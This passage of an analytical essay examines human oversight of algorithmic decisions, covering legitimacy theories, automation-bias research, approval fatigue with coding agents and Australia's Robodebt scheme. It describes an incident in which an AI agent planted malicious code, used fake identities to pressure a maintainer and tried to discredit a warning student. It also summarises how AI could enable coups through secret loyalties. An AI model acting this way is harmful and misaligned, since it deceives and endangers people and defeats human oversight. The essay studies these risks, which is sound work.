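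Two thirds of the voters prefer keeping it to fixing it, two thirds prefer fixing it to scrapping it, and two thirds prefer scrapping it to keeping it. The result then depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and better measurement doesn't solve it.

People also disagree about what counts as an error. Claimants may see a fall in successful claims as a failure, while the finance minister may see it as a success. A pilot can read an aircraft's height, but a ministry can keep its formula secret, and claimants who learn the formula can change their answers.

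The most fundamental difference is that the people a government steers are also supposed to be in charge of it, whereas an aircraft has no claim to choose its pilot. Supporters of public authorisation therefore need an argument from outside feedback theory about who has the right to steer.

### Danaher on rule by algorithm

One such argument comes from Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*. An "algocracy" is a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what the people in the system can do. It need not remove those people. A tax office whose software picks whom to audit could be an algocracy even if an official signs every letter. The argument has two premises:

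1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher models this on David Estlund's argument about rule by experts. Estlund thinks that people subject to coercive rules are owed reasons they can understand. He therefore resists giving power to whoever knows best, which would seem right if good results alone made authority legitimate. Danaher thinks both results and procedures count, so he concludes that algorithms have a political drawback, which a society might still decide to accept. He grants that they can catch tax evaders whom overworked officials miss, and that they might be less biased than those officials.

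Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where software puts each item wherever there is space. Workers know what the system is for, but they can't find anything without it. He fears that government could drift into the same condition, with each new system looking like an improvement.

He doubts that human review would prevent this. If nobody can understand how the software reached its result, the reviewer has no basis for questioning it. If only a few experts can understand it, citizens and judges have to rely on them, which replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts.

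The second premise is weaker than the first because whether it holds depends on the software. Most jobseekers could have followed Poland's table of points if the ministry had published it. A published table is easier to scrutinise than the private judgment of hundreds of clerks, so the algorithm could have increased public understanding. The premise is much more plausible for systems that learn their own rules from millions of records. Danaher also leaves it unclear how much understanding is enough, asking only that people understand more than a system's general purpose but not every detail.

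*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that he oversimplifies. It accepts that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because governing opaquely leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. Anyone who supports Danaher's conclusion then has to say what those duties are.

### Lazar on authority and explanation

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives an answer. He separates three questions about power: what it is for, how its holders use it, and who has the right to hold it. A good answer to one doesn't supply the others. A welfare office could make excellent decisions by a fair procedure and still have no right to make them. Lazar's argument runs roughly as follows:

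1. Governments and companies use computational systems to govern people, which means to settle and enforce the rules by which institutions work.
2. When the stakes are high, this is permissible only if they use the power in the right way and have the right to hold it. (Lazar allows an exception for some extremely valuable goals.)
3. They meet these conditions only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out that they do.
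4. People can find this out only if the powerful are able to explain their decisions.
5. Therefore, those who govern with such systems owe the community explanations.

To support the third premise, Lazar imagines a town that deputises 100 residents as litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders someone to pick up a wrapper. The stranger may be a constable, but nobody can check. Lazar concludes that the town tried but failed to give the constables authority.

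One could object that a fact can hold even when nobody can verify it. If officials count an election honestly and a fire then destroys the ballots, the winner still won. But a government that burned the ballots after every election would struggle to claim that its citizens controlled it, and this case seems closer to what Lazar has in mind.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what people can learn from an explanation. The government's software looked for overpaid benefits by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were rightly claiming benefits. The software then sent a debt notice. People could see the mistake without inspecting a neural network, as long as they knew which rule the system applied and that the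 government had no right to apply it.

Lazar therefore asks for less technical detail than one might expect. A government should be able to show what rules and data a system uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, and who made the choices behind it. It should also have a record that traces each decision back to the public through whoever delegated it. The government owes this explanation mainly to the community as a whole, so it need not explain every decision to every person. An army, for example, can explain itself to elected representatives in a closed session, because publishing its methods would help the enemy.

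A patient would probably choose an unexplained treatment over a well-understood one that works less well, so perhaps accuracy matters more than explanation. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case, because doctors can test a treatment in trials and they want the same thing as the patient. When a court detains a defendant because of a risk score, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released, and the defendant may have good reason to distrust the people running the system.

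The argument depends most on its second premise, that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, which Lazar assumes without much argument. Enoch observes in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that nothing is obvious about how democracy relates to legitimacy and authority, and someone who thinks competent rule is enough will reject the premise. Lazar replies that people ruled by a wise and kindly dictator still have a reason to overthrow him, because he stands above them and they do not govern themselves. Sean Donahue argues, in a paper that Stone summarises, that a people ruled by even an excellent AI would also lose the chance to achieve something morally good together. These reasons will persuade people who already value self-government for its own sake, but others may want evidence that it produces better decisions.

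### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

The case for spreading control among many people can be made without any theory of authority. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In April 1961, French generals seized Algiers to stop their government from giving up Algeria. Many of their conscripts would not follow them, and the revolt collapsed within days. In Berlin in 1920, civil servants refused to work for the leaders of the Kapp Putsch, which failed in less than a week amid a general strike.

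The report warns that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials could remove this check. A head of state could replace people who might refuse orders with systems loyal only to the head of state. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into widely used systems. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan and carry out a takeover. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers build systems that refuse to help with a coup, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable systems.

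The number of people needed to carry out an illegal order affects how likely it is to succeed. Suppose an order needs ten commanders, any one of whom could stop it, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. All ten obey only about 11% of the time. If one commander controls the same force through drones, the order succeeds 80% of the time. Real commanders watch each other, so their choices aren't independent, and a plotter will try to pick loyal ones. The figures still show that a rule requiring "a human in the loop" can miss this difference, because one commander satisfies it as well as ten do.

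Refusal can also block rightful orders. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, many officials in southern states resisted the ruling for years. If developers build refusal into machines, somebody has to specify which orders the machines should refuse, and others would have reason to seize that power. So the argument gives a strong reason not to concentrate control, but it doesn't show who should have it.

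### A tyrant can be in the loop

The simplest objection to the political reading is that it confuses the power to intervene in a decision with the right to do so. A dictator might use software that lists people to arrest. If he reads every file, asks good questions and strikes out the mistakes, and no arrest goes ahead without his signature, he is a human in the loop by any ordinary definition, and a more attentive one than most. Denying this because he has no right to rule replaces the question of who can intervene with the question of who should.

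A defender might answer that a person's power to intervene often depends on authority. When a clerk reverses a refusal, the claimant gets paid only because the payments office treats the clerk's decision as binding. The two crews at Überlingen could all move their controls, but they lacked a shared rule about whom to obey. This is a good point about how organisations work, but the people who carry out a decision need only recognise the authority behind it, as a dictator's police recognise his, whether or not the public granted it.

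It is better to concede that "human in the loop" describes an arrangement, even one that serves a dictator. The political reading is a claim about when human control is *adequate*, which depends on what the control is for. If the purpose is to remove mistakes from the arrest list, the dictator's control may be adequate. But when a government tells the public that a human is in the loop, it usually wants to reassure them that they can accept the system's decisions, and the dictator's careful checking doesn't give the people on his list that reassurance.

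### Himmelreich against "democratizing AI"

A critic can accept all of that and still reject the usual remedy, which is for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Himmelreich (2023), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, gives five objections to this remedy: extra participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, is morally short-sighted, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompted the call for it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administration that already makes and carries out decisions.

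The objection about legitimacy holds for a lot of software. A hospital that uses AI to plan its operating theatres makes no law and forces nobody to do anything. Lazar's account suggests that governing power needs authorisation, whether or not it involves AI. That would include a benefits system but not a photo filter.

It is less clear whether private companies need public authorisation, because a social network, for example, can say its users agreed to its terms. Lazar thinks such consent counts for little when people have no reasonable alternative, and when the data they share also reveals things about people who never agreed. He would apply the standards for governing power to the largest platforms. People who see a platform as private property will disagree, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that many AI systems draw on public subsidy, open-source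 code and other people's data, which weakens an absolute claim to ownership.

The time required is a serious problem for broad participation. If a city uses 300 algorithms and asks a panel of 50 residents to spend three days on each, it needs 45,000 days of their time, or about 200 people working full-time for a year. If the city doesn't pay them, mostly people with free time and confidence will come, and they may not be the people the algorithms affect most. Paying randomly selected residents would help, and the city could reserve panels for the few systems that decide something important. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* also aims to make AI democratically legitimate, but its conclusion is close to Himmelreich's. It favours indirect democratic oversight because direct participation could be too slow, costly and burdensome.

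A public can also authorise something unjust, such as software that investigates only immigrants for fraud. Supporters of authorisation can answer that constitutional rights and courts should limit what a majority may approve. That answer works, but in giving it they concede that authorisation alone can't make a system acceptable.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that eight common sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions. They note that people disagree about both what "democratizing AI" means and whether it is desirable. Himmelreich argues against broad and direct participation, so his arguments count for much less against a requirement that elected representatives approve the purpose of a welfare algorithm.

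### What the public needs to know

Most voters couldn't explain how a risk model works, and many wouldn't want to learn. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that nobody, including experts, can be well informed about every public question. He thought the public should only check the use of force, with the help of experts who disagree. Rahwan accepts much of this but thinks Lippmann overlooked the public's role in shaping values. For example, doctors can tell people how exercise affects their health, but not how much to care about their health.

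The division between facts and values can be made quite exact for a benefits system. Suppose a citizens' panel decides that wrongly refusing a disabled person is four times as bad as wrongly paying someone who doesn't qualify. Let p be the probability that a claimant qualifies. Refusing the claim then costs 4p on average and paying it costs 1 − p. Paying is better when

4p > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 0.2

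The panel needs no statistics to choose the four, and the engineers need no mandate to work out the 0.2.

The panel would also need to know the rule's practical consequences. If 1,000 claimants each have a 25% chance of qualifying, this rule pays all of them, and about 750 of the payments are wrong. Some members may want to reconsider the four when they hear that. But whoever explains the consequences could mislead them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons would therefore have competing experts give evidence, because a panel that hears only one side's experts is easy to capture. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, propose teaching the skills of oversight in schools and workplaces, but have not yet tested how well this works.

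The objection from ignorance therefore defeats the idea that the public should approve a model's technical details, but it is much weaker against the idea that the public should choose what the model is for and which mistakes matter most.

### Which public?

Bogiatzis-Gibbons starts from the principle that people who take part in an activity or are affected by it should control it, but admits that working out who is affected, and how much, is difficult. A driverless car affects its passengers, other drivers, pedestrians and tourists who arrive next year. An AI model from a Californian company may affect people in every country.

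The best reply is that ordinary politics copes with the same problem. Smoke from a power station crosses borders, but few people conclude that a country's parliament has no right to regulate the station. States can treat the people under their own law as the relevant public, then consult others and negotiate with their governments. Bogiatzis-Gibbons takes roughly this position, on the grounds that states enforce laws and are very unlikely to give foreigners votes.

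This reply works well for a benefits agency, whose claimants mostly live under the parliament that funds their benefits, but badly for weapons. Under Lazar's account, an army owes an explanation of its AI-assisted strikes to the representatives of the people it defends. If a strike hits a clinic abroad, the patients don't belong to the public that authorised it. The law of war may protect them, but it gives them no vote. Public authorisation is therefore not enough for adequate control in such a case.

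### Doesn't the law already authorise it?

If an elected parliament passes a law that sets up a benefits agency, and the agency buys software to carry out the law, the public has arguably authorised the software already. The agency's other equipment doesn't need a separate public vote either. Himmelreich's objection that a second authorisation would be redundant is strong here, and a second vote could even weaken the first by letting a small panel overrule a parliament.

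The reply depends on how much the law left open. Poland's parliament approved profiling but not the 20–60–20 split. The ministry's software therefore contained a policy that parliament had not made and that arguably conflicted with the statute's promise of help suited to each person. Lazar gives a similar example from copyright, where governments make platforms liable for pirated material, so the platforms write software that also removes material the law allows. The software in effect enforces a stricter rule that no legislature has passed.

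The argument from existing law is even weaker for companies. Zimmermann finds it implausible for large technology firms to call themselves aligned with democratic values just because they operate in countries with democratic procedures. A firm can obey every law in a democracy and still make choices for millions of people on matters the law doesn't address.

Existing institutions could close some of these gaps without a new assembly. Bogiatzis-Gibbons's "weak" democratic control would require governments to disclose the AI they use, to use it only under valid laws that voters can influence, and to accept supervision by a body independent of the executive. Helsinki and Amsterdam already keep public registers of their AI systems. His "strong" version also covers private AI, and would let citizens' assemblies consider whether a field such as child protection should use AI at all. The weak version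 is close to the better democratic administration that Himmelreich wants.

### How much of the political reading survives

None of these objections denies the weakest political reading, that putting a person in the loop has political effects such as shifting blame. The tyrant example illustrates it, since his careful signature makes the arrests look more respectable.

The middle version, that an institution must answer for the arrangement, also withstands the objections for systems that govern people. It doesn't require mass participation or an exact definition of the affected public. A court or an auditor can demand the explanations that Lazar describes. The tyrant would not meet this requirement, because nobody can impose consequences on him.

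The strongest version of the view, that the public must authorise the arrangement, is defensible only as a narrower claim about governing power: where a system allocates benefits, punishments or other things that people can't easily do without, a body answerable to the public should decide its purpose and main trade-offs. Green's second stage, in which such a body approves an algorithm before an agency adopts it, is one way to do this. The view fails as an account of what "human in the loop" means and as a demand that everyone take part in every decision about AI. Even the narrower claim rests on the belief that people have a right to govern themselves, so someone who cares only about results can consistently reject it.

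This narrower version also suggests which parts of the software need authorisation. A setting belongs to the legislature if changing it would shift benefits or burdens between groups on a scale that legislators would want to debate. Poland's 20–60–20 split meets that test, and so does the later change to 15–70–15. The number of points for each answer mostly doesn't, as long as officials choose the points to carry out a policy that parliament has seen. Some cases will be borderline, such as a cut-off that officials move slightly every month until the total change is large. If officials had to report the cumulative effect, parliament would notice such a change as long as someone there read the report.

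## Can an individual reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Under all five views of adequate control, a person still has to review what the machine has produced and notice if it is wrong. An army relies on an officer who understands the strike, and a rejected borrower relies on a bank employee. Auditors and parliaments can step in later, but they see only a sample of the decisions. A rule requiring human review protects people even where the institutions behind it are poor if reviewers catch most mistakes, but if they miss most of them, it mainly provides someone to blame.

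Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied whether people can catch a machine's mistakes. Most of their results are discouraging, though they are more mixed than critics of human oversight sometimes suggest.

### What automation leaves for people to do

The classic argument is about chemical plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The rest follows in steps:

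1. The designer can automate only what somebody can specify in advance. The operator keeps the rest, which is mostly the unusual and difficult situations, along with the job of watching the machine.
2. Those situations take skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice sends it swinging around the target. After years of watching a computer make the change, the experienced operator may do no better than the novice.
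3. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. A person who suddenly has to take over from a computer lacks that knowledge.
4. People usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average just when they have had the least practice.

Watching the machine is no easier. Long before Green, Bainbridge objected to asking people to check a computer that decides better than they do. She calls this "an impossible task" because the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Her claim is too strong when the reviewer knows something the machine doesn't.

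Bainbridge also saw that the damage could take a generation to appear. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand and still relied on that experience, which their successors would not have. Most developers who now review AI agents' code likewise learned by writing code themselves, so reviewers may do better today than they will in ten years.

Skill can also fade much faster. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time a few months afterwards. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

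### Watching for rare errors

People also get worse at watching within a single session, which psychologists call vigilance decline. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report whenever it made a double jump. Bainbridge concludes from such studies that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

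Those studies mostly concern people on the loop, who wait for something to happen. A reviewer in the loop has to act on every case, but rare errors are still a problem. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

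If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of a machine's errors as it improves. Anyone who uses the formula for when review reduces errors should therefore remeasure the reviewer's catch rate after each upgrade.

### Automation bias and the opposite error

A reviewer with automation bias accepts the machine's answer despite visible evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

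| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI, and the researchers made them wrong more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary practice.

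In an earlier experiment, showing clinicians how a deliberately biased model reached its answers produced no statistically significant improvement in their accuracy. Clinicians who saw only the model's predictions were right 61.7% of the time, well below their usual accuracy. When the model also explained its predictions, they were right 63.9% of the time, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

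Reviewers also make the opposite error of rejecting good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, and may accept wrong ones that fit their existing beliefs. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore replace one kind of mistake with another.

Sometimes people ignore the tool. A large trial in Britain's National Health Service gave family doctors an AI-enabled stethoscope. Medcalf explains in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that it did not significantly increase the number of heart failure diagnoses overall, mainly because many doctors didn't use it consistently.

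### People and AI together

The best summary of the earlier experiments is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It pools 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. It reports the results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation.

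People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from people working with AI would exceed one from people alone about 67% of the time, but one from the better of the two alone only about 44% of the time.

The comparison with people alone is encouraging for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI, but a regulator who relies on the doctor as a safeguard needs to know what the doctor adds to the AI. That depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). AI has overtaken people at many more tasks since 2023, so the discouraging result probably applies to more reviewers now.

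People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so this is fairly direct evidence about humans in the loop. But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that researchers may not have studied the tasks and arrangements that matter most in practice. Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure of a safeguard, because a reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy in normal operation could still be worth having if they stopped the machine when it malfunctioned.

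### A machine that gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would notice such a breakdown. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents still training under supervision, and only 11 were experienced doctors.

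Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had edited its answers so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In those last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings, which should have been another clue. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while the other half had to answer first and could then revise.

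Average accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than participants had done before seeing its answers. There were only two possible answers, so 58% accuracy in the last block means participants accepted false advice 42% of the time.

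Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported noticing the decline without being asked about it directly, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Those who judged first also became less confident in their unaided answers, although these were as accurate as before. Some seem to have blamed themselves for disagreeing with the machine.

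Part of the explanation may be statistical. The procedure never revealed the right answer, so participants had to judge the AI largely by how often they disagreed with it. Suppose a participant is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's.

| How often the AI is right | Disagreements to expect in ten cases |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 0% | 8 |

When the AI's accuracy dropped from 90% to 60%, this participant would see about two more disagreements, which a run of hard cases could easily explain. A hospital that pooled 1,000 cases at each accuracy level would see disagreements rise from about 260 to 440 and could hardly miss the change. Participants had less excuse in the last block, when they should have disagreed with the AI about most cases.

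A real system would rarely fail so completely within 40 cases, and a doctor in a clinic could also examine the patient. The trial therefore can't show how often doctors would miss a real fault. But it is evidence against the idea that people who do worse than a good AI will still notice when it starts failing.

### Hiring and public administration

Reviewers in offices often have no agreed right answer to compare with the machine's. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington study, 528 people chose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI. With no advice or unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. All of these would count as human decisions under a law that requires only that a human make the final choice.

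The evidence from government is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than an equivalent one from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because their experiment came soon after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits.

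These results suggest that some of what looks like automation bias is deference to advice in general, which would remain if an agency replaced its software with a human expert. They don't show that the civil servants were good at catching errors. Green, who surveyed research on a wider range of government decisions, was more pessimistic about reviewers.

### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

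Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous request before it made an automated check the default. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

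In the earlier example of a 50-step task, a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of harmful steps would reduce the chance that at least one gets through from 39% to about 35%.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

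The company was comparing people with its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Developers protecting their own code may well be more careful. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that they approve many actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). About half said that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Yet 61% of them often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running a privileged command or reading a file that contains secrets. The figure for the other developers, 67%, was not significantly different. Careful code review can't make up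 for this, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample wasn't representative, and many of the quick approvals were presumably for harmless actions.

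Supervision is also tiring. Most of the developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

It is less certain that supervising agents weakens people's ability to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does, but rely largely on studies of other kinds of automation and AI. They also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge didn't consider. If developers train a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model learns to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, which gives users even less reason to look closely.

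### Which remedies have evidence behind them

One way to try to reduce automation bias is to make reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that this and similar methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although people liked them less. The heart-sound trial showed no such benefit. In the block where the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time after seeing its answer, compared with 65% for those who saw the answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap on its own could be chance, but it is the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

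Reviewers who judged first gave better answers before seeing the AI's advice than after. A hospital might therefore do better to record the first answer and send disagreements with the AI to a colleague than to let the same doctor revise it.

Employers can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Planted errors might improve attention by making errors less rare, but there is a stronger case for using them to measure attention. That requires many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%, while catching 120 out of 200 narrows the range to about 53% to 67%. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. They might then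 reject good advice.

Giving reviewers fewer cases seems sensible, since Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands less than a third as often late in a session as early on. This evidence is indirect, because the study had no comparison group with a lighter workload. Another way to lighten the work is to divide it in advance, so that people and AI each do the parts they are better at. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled did this, and the average gain (g = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance.

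Training in how to use AI doesn't make doctors immune to its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with doctors who already had such training. Those given error-free advice scored about 85%, while those given some wrong recommendations scored about 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the damage.

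Telling reviewers afterwards whether they were right looks more promising. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 reanalysis of the papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results, finds tentative evidence that joint performance was better in experiments that gave this feedback. Explanations were associated with gains in joint performance when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. This is plausible, because people who learn the outcomes can find out which explanations to believe. But the experiments also differed in many other ways, so researchers still need to vary the feedback directly to test its effect.

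To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. Some operators would have welcomed this, since she knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop them switching to manual. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, but operators can still learn general strategies. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

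### When review works

In July 2026 a human reviewer stopped an AI agent from planting malicious code in public software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on a hacking exercise with open internet access and some of their usual safety filters switched off. One agent, which used Anthropic's model Mythos 5, submitted a malicious change to an open-source project, then created false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

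The maintainer had help from Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, who warned that the change contained code for installing malware (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026). The agent then used a false account to try to discredit Demir.

The maintainer was in a much better position than Anthropic's testers. The request came from a stranger, not from a tool that had been reliable fifty times that day. Nothing would happen until the maintainer approved it, and refusing had almost no downside.

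Even so, AISI says that the margin was narrow in several cases, because safety depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. An agent can also try many projects. If each maintainer had a 95% chance of refusing, an agent that approached 100 of them would have a better than 99% chance of getting past at least one.

This case and the experiments suggest that review is most likely to help when the reviewer is good at the task or has information the machine lacks, has time to examine something specific, later learns whether the machine was right, and can refuse without being punished. A reviewer can catch an occasional error without all of these conditions, but an organisation that provides none of them has little reason to expect review to help much.

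Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, described by Vaccaro and colleagues, show most clearly why it matters that people are good at the task. People used the same interface, with an equally accurate AI, for different tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right only 55% of the time and the AI again 73%, but together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

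Reviewers seem to oversee agents better when they have something specific to examine. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review. These included destructive commands and changes to live systems. These developers may simply be more careful, but a command shown with its likely effects is easier to judge than a bare request to continue.

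The freedom to refuse may be the hardest condition for an employer to guarantee. Polish clerks feared their supervisors, but a doctor may also fear a lawsuit. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that researchers found these doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor therefore has the same reason to follow the software as a caseworker who could be sued.

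## Do institutions and public procedures do better, and who decides when they conflict?

Employers, courts and legislatures decide how much time reviewers get, what they may see and what happens to them if they refuse. This is a good reason to look to institutions for oversight, but they, like reviewers, should be judged by whether they catch mistakes and how soon.

### Two benefit scandals

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that averaged people's yearly income to find overpaid benefits, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In that time the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The debts averaged roughly A$4,000 per person.

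Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 cases of mismatched income a year. The government wanted the new system to process about that many a week, so it required people to explain the mismatch online and averaged their income if they didn't. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that a Royal Commission later concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. This only partly supports human review, because staff still handled cases by hand in the scheme's first year and already used averaging. A careful official could have asked for a missing payslip, but had no authority to end averaging, which was unlawful.

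Other people had that authority, or could have alerted those who did. In early 2015 the social services department repeatedly warned the department developing the scheme that the law would need to change. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that the Royal Commission found the proposal that later went to Cabinet misleading. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. A Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme, but the government declined. Tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the tribunal did not publish these decisions and the department did not appeal them, so each decision cancelled one person's debt and left the method in place.

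A test case finally stopped the scheme. Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no lawful basis.

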